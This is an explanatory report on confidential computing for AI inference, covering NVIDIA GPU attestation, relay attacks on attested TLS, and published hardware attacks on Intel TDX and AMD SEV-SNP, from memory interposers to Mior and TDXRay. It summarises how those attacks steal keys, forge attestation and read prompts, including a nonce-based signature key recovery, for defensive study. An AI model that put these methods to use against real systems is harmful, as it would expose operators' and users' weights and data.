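The "driver" measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, but not the kernel driver itself, according to a reply in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. The kernel driver holds the session keys, and an altered driver could leak them while the GPU passed every test, so the processor's quote has to cover the driver. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* tells operators to register a fingerprint of the VM's whole disk image before a key server releases any production keys.

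### Which steps need NVIDIA's servers

| Step | Does it need an NVIDIA server? |
|---|---|
| Verify the signatures on certificates and report | No |
| Check for revoked certificates | Yes |
| Obtain the reference values | Yes, unless the verifier has stored the signed files |
| Compare the measurements | No |

Stored reference files keep their valid signatures, but NVIDIA can revoke a certificate at any time, so the verifier needs a recent answer to its revocation query. The host carries the VM's network traffic and can block that query. A careful verifier therefore rejects the GPU if no answer arrives, so an outage at NVIDIA could stop new jobs from starting.

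A customer can also hand the whole check to NVIDIA's online verifier. Another company's service may still rely on that verifier. For example, Intel's Trust Authority service accepts GPU evidence, but forwards it to NVIDIA's verifier and copies the results into its own token (a signed statement of results).

### Two genuine reports from two machines

Suppose an operator owns two servers. Server A runs a confidential VM, but its GPU is in ordinary mode. Server B has an idle H100 in confidential mode. A model's owner asks the operator for proof that the service is safe and sends the random number 7319.

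1. The VM on server A obtains a processor quote that contains 7319. It shows a genuine TDX processor and the expected firmware and kernel.
2. A program in the VM forwards 7319 to server B. The H100 there returns a signed report that contains 7319, and all its measurements match NVIDIA's values.
3. The model's owner verifies both documents and sends the VM the key to the weights.
4. The VM decrypts the weights and loads them into server A's GPU, where the host can read them.

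Nobody forged a signature or reused an old report. The owner wrongly assumed that the two chips were working together.

The substitution succeeded because the quote covered the VM's kernel but not the program that collected the GPU report. If the quote covered all the software, the owner could require a verifier that queries only the VM's own GPU. That verifier would also have to confirm that the GPU that signed the report is the one that shares session keys with the driver, since the host carries the messages and could send some of them to a different GPU. These checks would still depend on the processor's protection. TEE.fail, a physical attack on processor TEEs, used a GPU report from another machine after breaking that protection.

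### Tying the reports together

| Method | What it shows | Status for NVIDIA GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| The same fresh challenge in both reports | Neither report is old | In use |
| GPU report inside the processor's quote | Software in the VM presented this GPU report | In use in some systems |
| Session key in both reports | The two chips share an encrypted session | No documented product |
| TDISP interface report | The processor's security manager checked the device it connected | Not in NVIDIA's current modes |
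| Combined token | One verifier accepted both reports | Available from Intel, with a draft standard for Azure |

**A fresh challenge** does not join the reports, because the GPU on server B will sign any number it receives.

**Putting the GPU report inside the quote** is the most useful method available now. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system for renting servers from owners the customer has no reason to trust. The VM places the GPU's report and some details about the server in the TDX quote's user-data field. The field holds only 64 bytes, so the system presumably stores a hash of this data. *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential VMs under the server-management software Kubernetes, also includes GPU evidence in each server's combined report. In both systems, the VM's software chooses which GPU report to include,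 so the customer still has to know what that software is.

A shared session key would be better evidence if each chip added the key's fingerprint to its own report. The GPU would have to insert the fingerprint itself, in a field that outsiders cannot fill. If the fingerprint were sent to the GPU in place of the random challenge, the operator could send the same value to server B.

With TDISP, the processor does more of the checking. In Intel's version, the security manager confirms that the VM received the device's genuine certificates and measurements, and the VM could add that result to its quote. The customer would then rely on both the processor's security manager and the VM's software to connect the GPU to the VM.

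**A combined token** is more convenient because the customer has only one document to check. Intel describes the processor's TEE and the GPU's as independent, each with its own attestation service, and offers a combined check so that customers don't have to use both services. The draft *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal, 2026) proposes a standard token for TDX VMs with NVIDIA GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud, and requires a cryptographic link between the components before anyone releases a secret to them. However, a token cannot supply a link that the underlying reports lack. If a verifier accepted the two reports from the example without checking for a link, the customer would receive a valid token for two unrelated machines.

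### Where does the customer's connection end?

Even if the GPU and the VM belong together, the customer still has to send prompts to that VM, usually over TLS. A TLS connection starts with a handshake, in which the two sides exchange temporary public values to agree on a secret, as in SPDM. The server also signs part of the handshake to prove that it holds the private key for its certificate. The two sides then use the secret to derive the keys that encrypt the application's data.

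Attested TLS adds attestation to this process, so the client can check the server's hardware and software as well as its certificate. Researchers have found two weaknesses in attested TLS.

The first is diversion. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines Intel's RA-TLS and a draft standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that maintains TLS. Both replace the server's ordinary certificate with attestation evidence, which shows what software a machine is running but not whose machine it is. An attacker can therefore divert the connection to a different machine running the same software, perhaps one whose hardware the attacker can tamper with. Checking an ordinary certificate as well would show whose machine it is, provided that the certificate's private key stayed secret.

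*Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026), a paper accepted at the security conference ESORICS, examines the second weakness, relaying. In a relay attack, the client receives genuine evidence from one machine while its encrypted connection ends at another. News reports have confused the two attacks. For example, SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes the relay results as diversion.

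The researchers studied designs that send the evidence during the handshake. They used ProVerif, a program that assumes the encryption is unbreakable and searches for sequences of messages that defeat a protocol's goals. The server can put a value of its choice in the signed evidence to tie it to the connection, and they tested seven choices:

| Value in the evidence | Who used it |
|---|---|
| The client's TLS random number | Meta's Private Processing, originally |
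| A separate attestation challenge | – |
| An "early exporter", calculated from the client's first message | – |
| The server's public key | – |
| Challenge and early exporter | – |
| Challenge and public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a prototype from the Confidential Computing Consortium, and Meta's updated design |
| Challenge, public key and early exporter | A version of the IETF draft |

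None of the seven prevented relaying, but some attacks are much harder than others. If the evidence contains only the client's random number, the attacker forwards that number to a genuine server and presents the resulting evidence as its own. If the evidence contains the server's public key, the attacker also has to steal the matching private key. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the US government's entry for the flaw in Cocos AI, lists three ways to steal it: physical access to the server, transient execution attacks (which exploit work a processor does speculatively) and side channels.

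Most of the affected products therefore fail only after some other protection has failed. An attacker who can read a TLS key out of a VM's memory may be able to read prompts there too. The flaw still matters, because an attacker with a single stolen key can redirect a whole session to an unprotected machine. In their reply, *TLS and TEEs*, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina accept that Cocos AI's security rested entirely on the secrecy of this key. They add that Cocos creates a new key for every connection, which leaves an attacker little time to steal it.

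Part of the difficulty is that the server sends its evidence before TLS can calculate the key for application data, which depends on the handshake messages up to the server's final one. The evidence therefore cannot contain anything derived from the key that will protect the prompt. The researchers conclude that evidence sent during the handshake can at best be tied to the earlier key that encrypts part of the handshake.

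Ordinary security reviews can miss such problems. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026) reports that the security company Trail of Bits missed the relay attack when it reviewed Meta's system. One of its reviewers confirmed that the company had not used formal methods such as ProVerif.

### Fixes and replies

Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, record how developers had responded by September:

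| System | Response |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Acknowledged the flaw in February and later redesigned its protocol |
| Edgeless Systems' Contrast | Published an advisory in July; the researchers consider it still vulnerable |
| Meta's Private Processing | Changed the value in its evidence; the researchers consider it still vulnerable |
| Confidential Computing Consortium prototype | Archived in July |
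| IETF draft on attestation in TLS | Withdrawn in July |
| Privasys | Moved two of its software projects to attestation after the handshake in September |

Cocos AI's new design, in version 0.9.0, completes the handshake first. The client then sends a new challenge, and both sides combine it with the session's secrets to calculate a value (Oina and Miladinovic, *Beyond the Identity Crisis*). The server puts a fingerprint of that value and its public key in the evidence, and the client checks the fingerprint against its own calculation. A relay involves two TLS sessions, one between the client and the attacker and one between the attacker and the genuine server. The sessions have different secrets, so the values do not match, even if the attacker has stolen the server's private key.

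The researchers recommend this approach, though it has to be implemented correctly. In August, Cocos AI published two more advisories about its attested TLS code, both with a severity score of 9.1 out of 10. In one, Cocos AI said that the software could accept AMD evidence even when the field that should tie it to the session was empty.

If attestation comes after the handshake, the client must also avoid sending secrets until attestation succeeds. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, which adds a gate on the client's side. The gate lets the client's first message through but holds back everything after it, including any prompt, while the server provides evidence that its temporary public value for this connection came from inside the VM. The gate releases the held data if the evidence is valid and discards them otherwise.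 TLSLatch does not change the TLS messages, so existing services can use it.

In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (2026), Van Lare, an executive at Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, correctly places the flaw in the protocol, not the hardware. Van Lare proposes instead to attest each machine first, give a shared secret only to machines that pass, and use that secret to set up the connection. An impostor that never received the secret could not connect. But whoever hands out the secret must also be sure that it goes to the machine that produced the evidence, so the binding problem returns at that step. The scheme also fails if the secret leaks.

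Sardar and colleagues call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing, partly because CVE-2026-33697 has a higher severity score (7.5) than several hardware attacks. The comparison is unreliable because TEE.fail has no score and stealing the key needed to exploit CVE-2026-33697 may itself require a hardware attack. Their list of 14 published entries also counts the original Cocos flaw three times, as the company's advisory, the CVE and a European record.

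### Can a machine prove where it is?

A customer has reason to care which genuine machine is doing the work, because some are safer than others. Processor makers exclude active tampering with the hardware from their threat models, and researchers have built interposers for less than $1,000 that extract attestation keys. A machine in a guarded data center is therefore safer than an identical one in an attacker's workshop, but their attestation reports can look the same.

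Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, propose a second source of evidence. Many servers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that records fingerprints of the software a computer starts and signs the record. Google and other cloud companies can also give each VM a virtual TPM. In Proof of Cloud, the cloud company issues the certificate for the TPM, which identifies the machine as one of its own. The customer's check has three parts:

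1. The TDX quote shows that the VM is running on a genuine Intel processor and includes fingerprints of its firmware, kernel and applications.
2. The virtual TPM's signed record contains fingerprints of the same software and leads back to the cloud company's certificate.
3. The verifier compares the two sets of fingerprints. If they match, it accepts that both describe the same VM.

When the customer rents a whole physical server, Intel's measured-startup feature also records the hypervisor, so the customer can check it too. The group built a version on Google Cloud servers with TDX and proved, in a mathematical model, that the design resists attempts to combine evidence from different machines, even if the host's software is malicious.

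The comparison in the third step needs fingerprints that differ between VMs, but two VMs that start from the same image can produce the same ones. Rezabek and colleagues note that the first TPM register alone is not unique enough. The design does not yet work on AMD's SEV-SNP, which measures a VM only at launch and so lacks the later measurements that the design compares. It also does not work where a paravisor beneath the VM's operating system keeps separate measurements.

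Proof of Cloud assumes that the cloud company is honest about its buildings and protects them. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud company would lose more through damage to its reputation than it could gain by tampering with its own servers. That is plausible for most customers' data, but less so when a company rents servers from a direct competitor in AI or fears that a government could compel the cloud company to cooperate. The design mainly benefits users of a service that a small company runs on a large cloud, because they can check that the small company has not moved the service to its own hardware. The scheme ties only the CPU to the data center, so it needs one of the methods above to include the GPU.

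A simpler approach is to recognize individual chips. Every TDX VM can read an identifier unique to its processor, and an NVIDIA GPU's certificate identifies the chip. The customer then needs a trustworthy list of which chips belong to whom. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that organizations endorse their own machines, so that a customer can reject a connection to any other machine. It argues that this also stops relay attacks, because a trustworthy organization would not let anyone steal keys by physical means. But NVD's entry lists ways to steal keys without touching the machine, so an endorsement does not replace tying the evidence to the connection.

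Other proposals measure the network or the hardware. The *Decentralized Compute* system expects all of a VM's attestation requests to come from the same internet address, which makes it harder to move the VM unnoticed. An operator who controls that address could still forward the traffic. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses small differences in memory timing to recognize a GPU and adds evidence of its network location. It needs neither a TEE nor a key from the manufacturer, so it could work on consumer cards that have no confidential mode.

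A remote user can measure network delay to set an upper limit on how far away a machine is. Signals travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so a machine that replies within one millisecond must be within about 100 kilometers. An operator can make a machine seem farther away but not closer. Even an exact distance would not show whether the machine is in a guarded data center or in a workshop across the street.

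## What happens to the GPU's protection when the processor's fails?

NVIDIA's confidential mode relies on the confidential VM being secure. The VM holds the session keys and handles prompts, answers and weights in plaintext, so an attacker who can read its private memory doesn't need to attack the GPU.

Stolen session keys could also expose what is in the GPU. The host carries all the ciphertext between the VM and the GPU, so it could record that traffic and decrypt it later with the keys. It could probably send the GPU its own commands, such as one to copy weights out of the compute protected region, because the GPU authenticates the VM only by its keys. No one seems to have demonstrated either attack, but both follow from how confidential mode works.

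An attacker who steals the key a processor uses to sign its attestation quotes can also set up an unprotected machine, forge its attestation, and persuade customers to send it their weights and prompts.

### How encrypted memory gave away a signing key

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues published such an attack in *TEE.fail*. It targets DDR5, the current generation of server memory. They built an interposer that sits between a memory module and its slot and records the traffic between them. The equipment cost under $1,000 second-hand, and they assembled it with tweezers and simple soldering irons. An earlier estimate for this kind of equipment was about $170,000.

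The interposer captured only ciphertext, but Intel and AMD use deterministic encryption for main memory. As *TEE Anchor* explains, the processor includes the physical address in the calculation, so the same data produces different ciphertext at different addresses. At a single address, however, the same data always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. An observer can therefore tell when a value repeats there, and can recognize it if they already know what it was the first time.

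This was enough to recover a signing key. To sign a message, the software picks a fresh secret number k and multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by it. To save time, it first computes a table of small multiples of the point, then works through k a few bits at a time, looking up one table entry per step. With four bits per step, for example, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit k takes 64 lookups. The researchers recorded the ciphertexts of the table entries and matched each later lookup to one of them, which revealed k.

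Once k is known, the private key d follows from a single signature. The numbers r and s that make up a standard elliptic-curve signature satisfy

s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod n,

where h is a fingerprint of the message and n is a public constant. Rearranging gives d = r⁻¹(sk − h) mod n, and the attacker knows everything on the right.

The interposer could watch only one of the server's 16 memory channels, so the group altered the host's operating system to steer the relevant traffic there. An untrusted host already has the control over the operating system that this step requires. Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attack requires compromising the kernel and takes three minutes.

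The group extracted the provisioning certification key from a server with a 5th-generation Intel Xeon. An Intel-signed enclave uses this key to certify the keys that sign quotes, so the group could certify keys of its own and sign any TDX quote it liked, on any processor. The server was running the latest updates, and Intel's attestation service rated it "UpToDate".

Researchers used a memory bus interposer to recover signing keys from OpenSSL inside a confidential VM on an AMD Zen 5 server. AMD's ciphertext hiding feature was on, but it only stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory through the processor, and the interposer reads the bus directly. OpenSSL's signing code takes the same time whatever the key, which defeats timing attacks but does not stop ciphertext from repeating.

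### A genuine GPU report for unprotected work

Chuang and colleagues then tested what a forged quote could do to AI services. They chose dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running applications under TDX. They ran two applications without TEE protection: a service for Jupyter notebooks (documents that combine text and code) and a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation because the group presented another computer's GPU report as their own.

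The GPU had no flaw, and its signature was genuine. This was the binding problem from the previous section, made worse because the forged quote attested to software that was not running.

Tying the two reports together would not have been enough. An attacker who can forge quotes could run NVIDIA's driver in an ordinary VM, connect it to a real H100 in confidential mode, and hold the session keys. The GPU would encrypt everything correctly, but the attacker could still read the data inside the VM.

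Better protection for Intel's attestation enclave would not solve the problem either. In another test, Chuang and colleagues ignored attestation and took a private key directly from an enclave of Secret, a blockchain network whose machines share one master key. They then used the private key to obtain the master key. Confidential VMs make a calculation similar to the one that exposed the private key when they agree on keys with a GPU, so those keys may be at risk too, though the group does not report testing this.

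### From watching memory to changing it

Two attacks on DDR4, the previous generation of memory, appeared a few weeks before TEE.fail. WireTap, from the same universities, also matched repeated ciphertexts. Battering RAM instead changed what the processor read. Its interposer behaves normally while the server starts and checks its memory. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attacker can then switch it to redirect protected addresses to locations the attacker controls.

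According to Keysight (2025), both attacks work because the processor encrypts memory but does not check its integrity (that nobody has altered the data) or its freshness (that the data is the latest version).

DDR5 uses a new command format that blocks Battering RAM's redirection, so for a year the known attacks on DDR5 could only observe memory traffic. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) changed that in September with an interposer that makes the memory module discard writes. The processor receives no warning, and when it reads the location again, the old value decrypts correctly.

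| Attack | Memory | What the interposer does | Cost | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Records ciphertext | About $1,000 | Exposes SGX attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Redirects addresses | Under $50 | Reads and writes SGX memory; falsifies SEV-SNP attestation |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Records ciphertext | Under $1,000 | Forges TDX quotes; extracts keys from SEV-SNP VMs |
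| DDRop | DDR5 | Drops writes | $159 | Reads TDX VMs; forges TDX measurements |

The price of DDRop's interposer covers parts but not research or assembly. The device runs at full speed, so it is harder to notice than TEE.fail's interposer, which slowed the memory to suit old laboratory equipment. DDRop's interposer takes minutes to install, and the rest of the attack runs in software.

Researchers took over page tables under TDX by stopping writes from reaching memory. The TDX module keeps each VM's page tables in encrypted memory and fills each new table with empty entries. If those writes are lost, the page keeps whatever the attacker left there, and the module treats it as a valid table. The attacker's own VM can then reach any physical address in the server.

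This led to two results:

- **Reading a victim's memory.** Every TDX VM has a setting that says whether the host may debug it. The attacker overwrote a victim's setting without knowing the victim's key, so the new value decrypted to random bits and had a 50% chance of turning debugging on. The host could then copy the VM's memory in plaintext and restore the original setting, and the victim's attestation still looked normal.
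- **Forging a measurement.** The attacker started a malicious VM and replaced its launch measurement with that of a trusted one. The TDX module then reported the false measurement as true.

The forged measurement is especially bad for a customer who wants a trustworthy GPU. The quote comes from a genuine processor, which may be in a reputable data center and on the customer's list of approved chips. The attacker could also attach a genuine confidential GPU to the malicious VM, and that GPU would pass every check.

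De Meulemeester and colleagues also showed that DDRop can interfere with confidential VMs on AMD processors, but they report forged attestation only for TDX.

### Do existing defenses detect old data?

AMD's Reverse Map Table stops an attacker who has only software from replaying memory, which means making the processor accept an old value again, but it does not stop DDRop. If a hypervisor tried to write old ciphertext back into a VM's page, the table would refuse the write. DDRop instead keeps the VM's own legitimate write from arriving, so the table has nothing to refuse. Descriptions of confidential VMs sometimes say that they prevent replay, and *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026), for example, credits the table with this, but the claim is right only for software attacks.

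TDX has an optional mode called cryptographic integrity, which stores a short authentication code with each block of memory. This catches altered ciphertext and data written under a different key. But a dropped write leaves the old block and its old code in place, and they still match. According to De Meulemeester and colleagues, the mode would protect a victim's debug setting, which is encrypted with a different key from the attacker's VM, but attackers could still forge the measurement of their own VM. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) likewise reports that the results against victim VMs apply only to TDX's default mode, logical integrity.

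Encrypted links detect replay because each end keeps a counter and checks that messages arrive in order. Memory is harder to protect this way, since a program can read any block at any time. The processor would need a version number for every block and a safe place to store these numbers. A terabyte of memory contains about 17 billion 64-byte blocks, so at eight bytes each, the version numbers alone would fill 137 GB.

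Intel's original SGX for personal computers protected against replay, but only for up to 512 MB of memory. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up this protection on servers to cover up to 1 TB. As a result, a 256 KiB tensor is better protected against replay on its way to the GPU than in the main memory it came from.

### Attacks through AMD's internal network

Interposer attacks require physical access to the server. A group at ETH Zurich found four ways to break SEV-SNP without an interposer, all through the Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of an AMD processor. The group calls the family XCA, for interconnect corruption attacks.

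AMD relies on its Secure Processor, a small separate core that fills in the Reverse Map Table when the server starts and later manages confidential VMs. It reaches main memory over the fabric, whose routing rules determine whether the address in each request leads to main memory or to a device. All four attacks interfere with the path between the Secure Processor and memory, without changing the Secure Processor's code.

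The **Fabricked** attack uses the server's startup firmware (BIOS or UEFI), which AMD considers untrusted but which sets the fabric's routing rules for devices. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, found that these rules take priority over those for memory. They added a device rule that covered part of main memory, which misrouted the Secure Processor's first entries for the ownership table. The table then failed to keep the hypervisor out. They forged attestation reports and turned on debugging for a victim's VM.

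BreakFAST makes the Secure Processor change settings that the hypervisor cannot change itself. The hypervisor moves the control registers of a component on the chip so that they overlap with ordinary memory, then requests a routine Secure Processor operation on that memory. The Secure Processor writes the hypervisor's chosen value into the registers instead. Giersfeld and colleagues used this to turn off the IOMMU's ownership checks, so any device under the host's control could read and write a confidential VM's private memory. The attack took between 1 and 25 milliseconds and worked every time on Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors.

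XCA's *Staleus* (2026) describes a setting that lets the hypervisor make the Secure Processor skip the main cores' caches. These caches hold recent values, which the chip normally makes sure the Secure Processor sees. When it skips them, the Secure Processor may read old data from memory, or a later write from a cache may erase the Secure Processor's update. The researchers used this to forge the page that holds a VM's measurement and debug policy.

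AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes Staleus as dependent on a race condition that requires precise timing, while the researchers report a 100% success rate. Both could be right, because the hypervisor decides when the cores run and when the Secure Processor receives commands, so it may be able to win the race every time.

### Mior: a graphics card in place of memory

Mior, which the group presented at a security conference in November 2026, is the most relevant attack here because it uses a PCIe device against the processor. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes the attack as sending the Secure Processor's reads and writes to an attacker's device instead of main memory.

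According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the attack works as follows:

1. A modified BIOS leaves the chip's memory-routing settings unlocked.
2. While SEV-SNP starts up, the attacker diverts some of the Secure Processor's accesses to the memory of a graphics card.
3. The Secure Processor writes the first entries of the ownership table to the card. The researchers believe that it then reads them back to check them. The card returns the right values, so startup finishes without an error.
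4. Part of the real table in main memory remains uninitialized, including the entry that protects the table itself.
5. The hypervisor changes the table's protections and turns on debugging for a confidential VM that had prohibited it. It then uses the Secure Processor's own debug commands to read and write the VM's memory.

The first test succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. In a second test, the group replaced a malicious VM's measurement with one taken from a harmless VM. A customer who checked the attestation report would therefore have seen the fingerprint of harmless software. Ciphertext hiding was on in both tests but did not help because the Secure Processor decrypted the data for the attacker.

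Mior uses the card only to store and return data, so it does not exploit a flaw in the GPU. GPU attestation, IDE and TDISP would not stop it, because the card belongs to the attacker and the victim never has to accept it. Almost any AI server has a suitable card.

An attacker needs control of the BIOS as well as the hypervisor, but the researchers argue that AMD's own threat model treats the BIOS as untrusted and that a cloud operator controls it. They tested one processor, the Zen 5 EPYC 9135. They consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips potentially vulnerable but had no setup for changing those chips' BIOS. The fix for Fabricked does not stop Mior, which has a different cause.

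### Reading prompts before they reach the GPU

Some attacks leave the VM's memory and attestation intact and watch how the VM behaves. Before a language model can use a prompt, a tokenizer converts the text into numbers by looking up each word or part of a word in a large table. This normally happens on the processor, so the GPU's protection doesn't cover it.

In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) recovered prompts by tracking the tokenizer's table lookups in a TDX VM. The host can temporarily block the VM's pages, and each fault reveals which page the VM tried to use. Cache behavior narrows the location to 64 bytes. The table's layout is public, so the sequence of locations reveals the sequence of tokens. The group tested the tokenizers of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, and some of the prompts contained credit card or Social Security numbers. The attack runs entirely in software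 on the host and worked on three generations of Xeon, including the recent Xeon 6736P.

The researchers also recovered a key from a version of AES that uses lookup tables, a standard test for this kind of attack. That result probably does not extend to the GPU's session keys, because the VM encrypts GPU transfers with the processor's AES instructions, which do not use lookup tables.

Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) answers that software inside the VM can prevent the attack by following the company's guidance on side channels. Hornetz and colleagues show that this is practical for tokenizers. They built a tokenizer that handles Llama 3.2's full vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and makes memory accesses that look the same for every prompt. They call the slowdown acceptable because running the model still takes most of the time. But each AI service has to adopt such a tokenizer, and any other part of the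 service that looks up secrets in a table must be protected the same way.

TDISP may incidentally limit TDXRay. The TDX module does not let the host block a VM's pages while a device has access to the VM's private memory, so TDXRay's page tracking should stop working. Its cache measurements do not depend on blocking pages and might still leak information, though less precisely. Hornetz and colleagues do not report testing this.

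*SKYFALL*, by researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, describes a newer leak in AMD processors. The hypervisor deliberately makes a VM fail to start, which leaves part of the VM's saved state in the processor's cache. The hypervisor can then read that data through a known class of AMD flaws. The Hacker News reports that the team recovered a disk-encryption key from a test VM whose kernel they had changed to pause while the key was in the processor's registers. A real attacker would have to stop the VM at the right moment by other means, which the team considers possible. GPU session keys also pass through registers when the VM encrypts a transfer, so they could be exposed in the same way.

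### Google's review of TDX

The software that enforces the protection can also have ordinary bugs. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of version 1.5 of the TDX module for Google, conducted with Intel's help and access to the source code. The reviewers found one vulnerability that let a hypervisor fully compromise a confidential VM and four that leaked the module's own confidential memory. Intel fixed all five before Google published the report in February. Google found no evidence that anyone had used them against its customers.

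Version 1.5 added live migration and the ability to run VMs within a confidential VM. These features brought 34,862 lines of code, all in the trusted computing base. Device support adds more code to it, which the review did not cover. The review also left out side channels and MCHECK, which checks the server's configuration and whose source code the reviewers could not access.

Intel's design still benefits from reviews like this because outsiders can read the module's code and find flaws before attackers do. They cannot do this with the firmware in NVIDIA's GPUs, which is closed.

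### Should physical attacks count?

Intel and AMD both exclude memory interposers from their security guarantees. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the attack extends to 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors but keeps physical attacks of this type out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations because it also considers such attacks out of scope. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* responds the same way to a report of attacks that redirect memory addresses.

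The companies can fairly say that they published these limits in advance. Intel also knew about the danger of replay before DDRop. In its notice on the DDR4 attacks, Intel says the security company Fortanix had reported a potential attack with an interposer that could replay data, and puts that attack outside the protection its memory encryption offers.

The case against the exclusion is that customers buy confidential computing to avoid trusting the operator, who has physical access to the machines. De Meulemeester and colleagues list several parties who could get such access: data-center staff, suppliers who handle the hardware in transit, and governments that can compel it. Chuang and colleagues argue that server TEEs are designed on the assumption that the operator will keep the machine physically secure, while many applications use them because the operator isn't trusted.

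NVIDIA says that confidential mode should withstand interposers on main memory, but the protection of main memory depends on Intel's or AMD's encryption, and neither company supports that claim. A GPU customer who reads only NVIDIA's documentation could therefore expect protection that none of the three companies provides.

The exclusion is therefore reasonable for a customer who trusts a large cloud company's buildings and mainly fears its software, a hacked hypervisor, or other customers, but not for one who fears the cloud company itself. Customers of a small operator fall in between. Location checks and lists of approved chips, which Chuang and colleagues also recommend, protect them against the operator but not against whoever runs the secure location.

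Companies sometimes address flaws they consider "out of scope". AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* covers a flaw that requires physical access, and AMD released firmware for it in December 2025 as an extra layer of defense. AMD seems to have acted in this case because firmware could repair the flaw, whereas it cannot repair the memory encryption.

### What an update can repair

| Flaw | Known to affect | Remedy |
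|---|---|---|
| WireTap, Battering RAM | Servers with DDR4 memory | New hardware |
| TEE.fail, DDRop | TDX, server SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory | New hardware |
| Fabricked | EPYC 7003 to 9005 series | Firmware from late 2025 |
| BreakFAST | Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Firmware |
| Staleus | Zen 4 and Zen 5 | AMD has published an advisory |
| Mior | Zen 5; possibly Zen 3 and Zen 4 | Firmware dated August 2026, with more planned for December |
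| Skyfall | AMD EPYC | Microcode dated August 2026, with firmware planned for November |
| TDXRay | Three generations of Intel Xeon | Changes to software in the VM |
| Google's TDX findings | Older versions of the TDX module | Module 1.5.24, 1.5.25 or 2.0.14, depending on the processor |

Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors. Future chips would have to vary the ciphertext on every write to stop TEE.fail and track the latest version of each block to stop DDRop. The protected memory of older PC processors had both features, but *TEE Anchor* notes that Intel has discontinued that line, partly for performance reasons. The paper calls waiting for a hardware fix unrealistic as of 2026. Firmware could perhaps read critical page tables back to check that they were written, but a VM's ordinary writes would remain exposed.

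TDXRay also describes a partial hardware remedy. If caches distinguished data under different encryption keys, the host could no longer measure the VM's cache use in this way, and services would have less need to rewrite their software.

The firmware fixes for AMD's fabric take time to reach customers. AMD sends them to server makers, who prepare a BIOS update that the operator then has to install. For Fabricked, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* dates the EPYC 9005 firmware to November 26, 2025, and *AMD Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), by the server maker Thomas-Krenn, dates the EPYC 7003 version to December 15. AMD (2026) lists the BreakFAST firmware in its May bulletin, about eight months after the researchers reported the flaw.

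A hostile operator has no reason to install these updates, so customers should refuse machines that lack them. The firmware version affects the attestation evidence, and AMD publishes the minimum values to look for. Intel gives each trusted component a security version number and can mark older versions as less secure.

This works only while the attestation keys remain secret. *TEE.fail* forged quotes for a fully updated Intel machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack that extracts the secret seed behind the attestation key of AMD's EPYC 7003 (Milan) processors. The seed is part of the chip, so an update cannot replace it. Someone who copied it before the update could presumably keep forging reports that show the newest firmware, and the customer would have to stop accepting that processor.

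## How much speed does the protection cost in inference and training?

Confidential mode hardly slows the GPU's own arithmetic. On a B300, a Blackwell GPU, Yin and Wang multiplied large matrices at 1,574 trillion operations per second with protection off and 1,570 trillion with it on. The delays come from sending commands and data between the VM and the GPU, and from sending data between GPUs. A job's slowdown therefore depends on how often it communicates.

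A language model generates text in two phases. During prefill, it reads the whole prompt at once and produces the first token of the answer. During decode, it produces one more token per step for each request. A server usually handles a batch of requests together. A decode step can take only a few milliseconds, so a delay of a few microseconds matters if it occurs hundreds of times per step.

### Paired tests on eight B200s

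Asad and Grunseid ran each job twice on the same server, which had Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight B200 GPUs. They ran it once in a TDX VM with the GPUs in confidential mode and once in an ordinary VM with that mode off. The GPUs, disks and model files stayed the same, so the results show the combined slowdown from TDX and the GPUs' protection. They restarted the server between runs because an earlier test could leave a GPU in a bad state. In one early run without a restart, they measured a 16% loss on a job that actually lost 2%.

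Most of the inference tests used SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models, either in its standard form or with NVIDIA's patches for confidential mode.

| Job | GPUs | Effect of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, standard SGLang | 1 | 34% to 39% less output |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B, standard SGLang | 1 | 2% to 3% less output |
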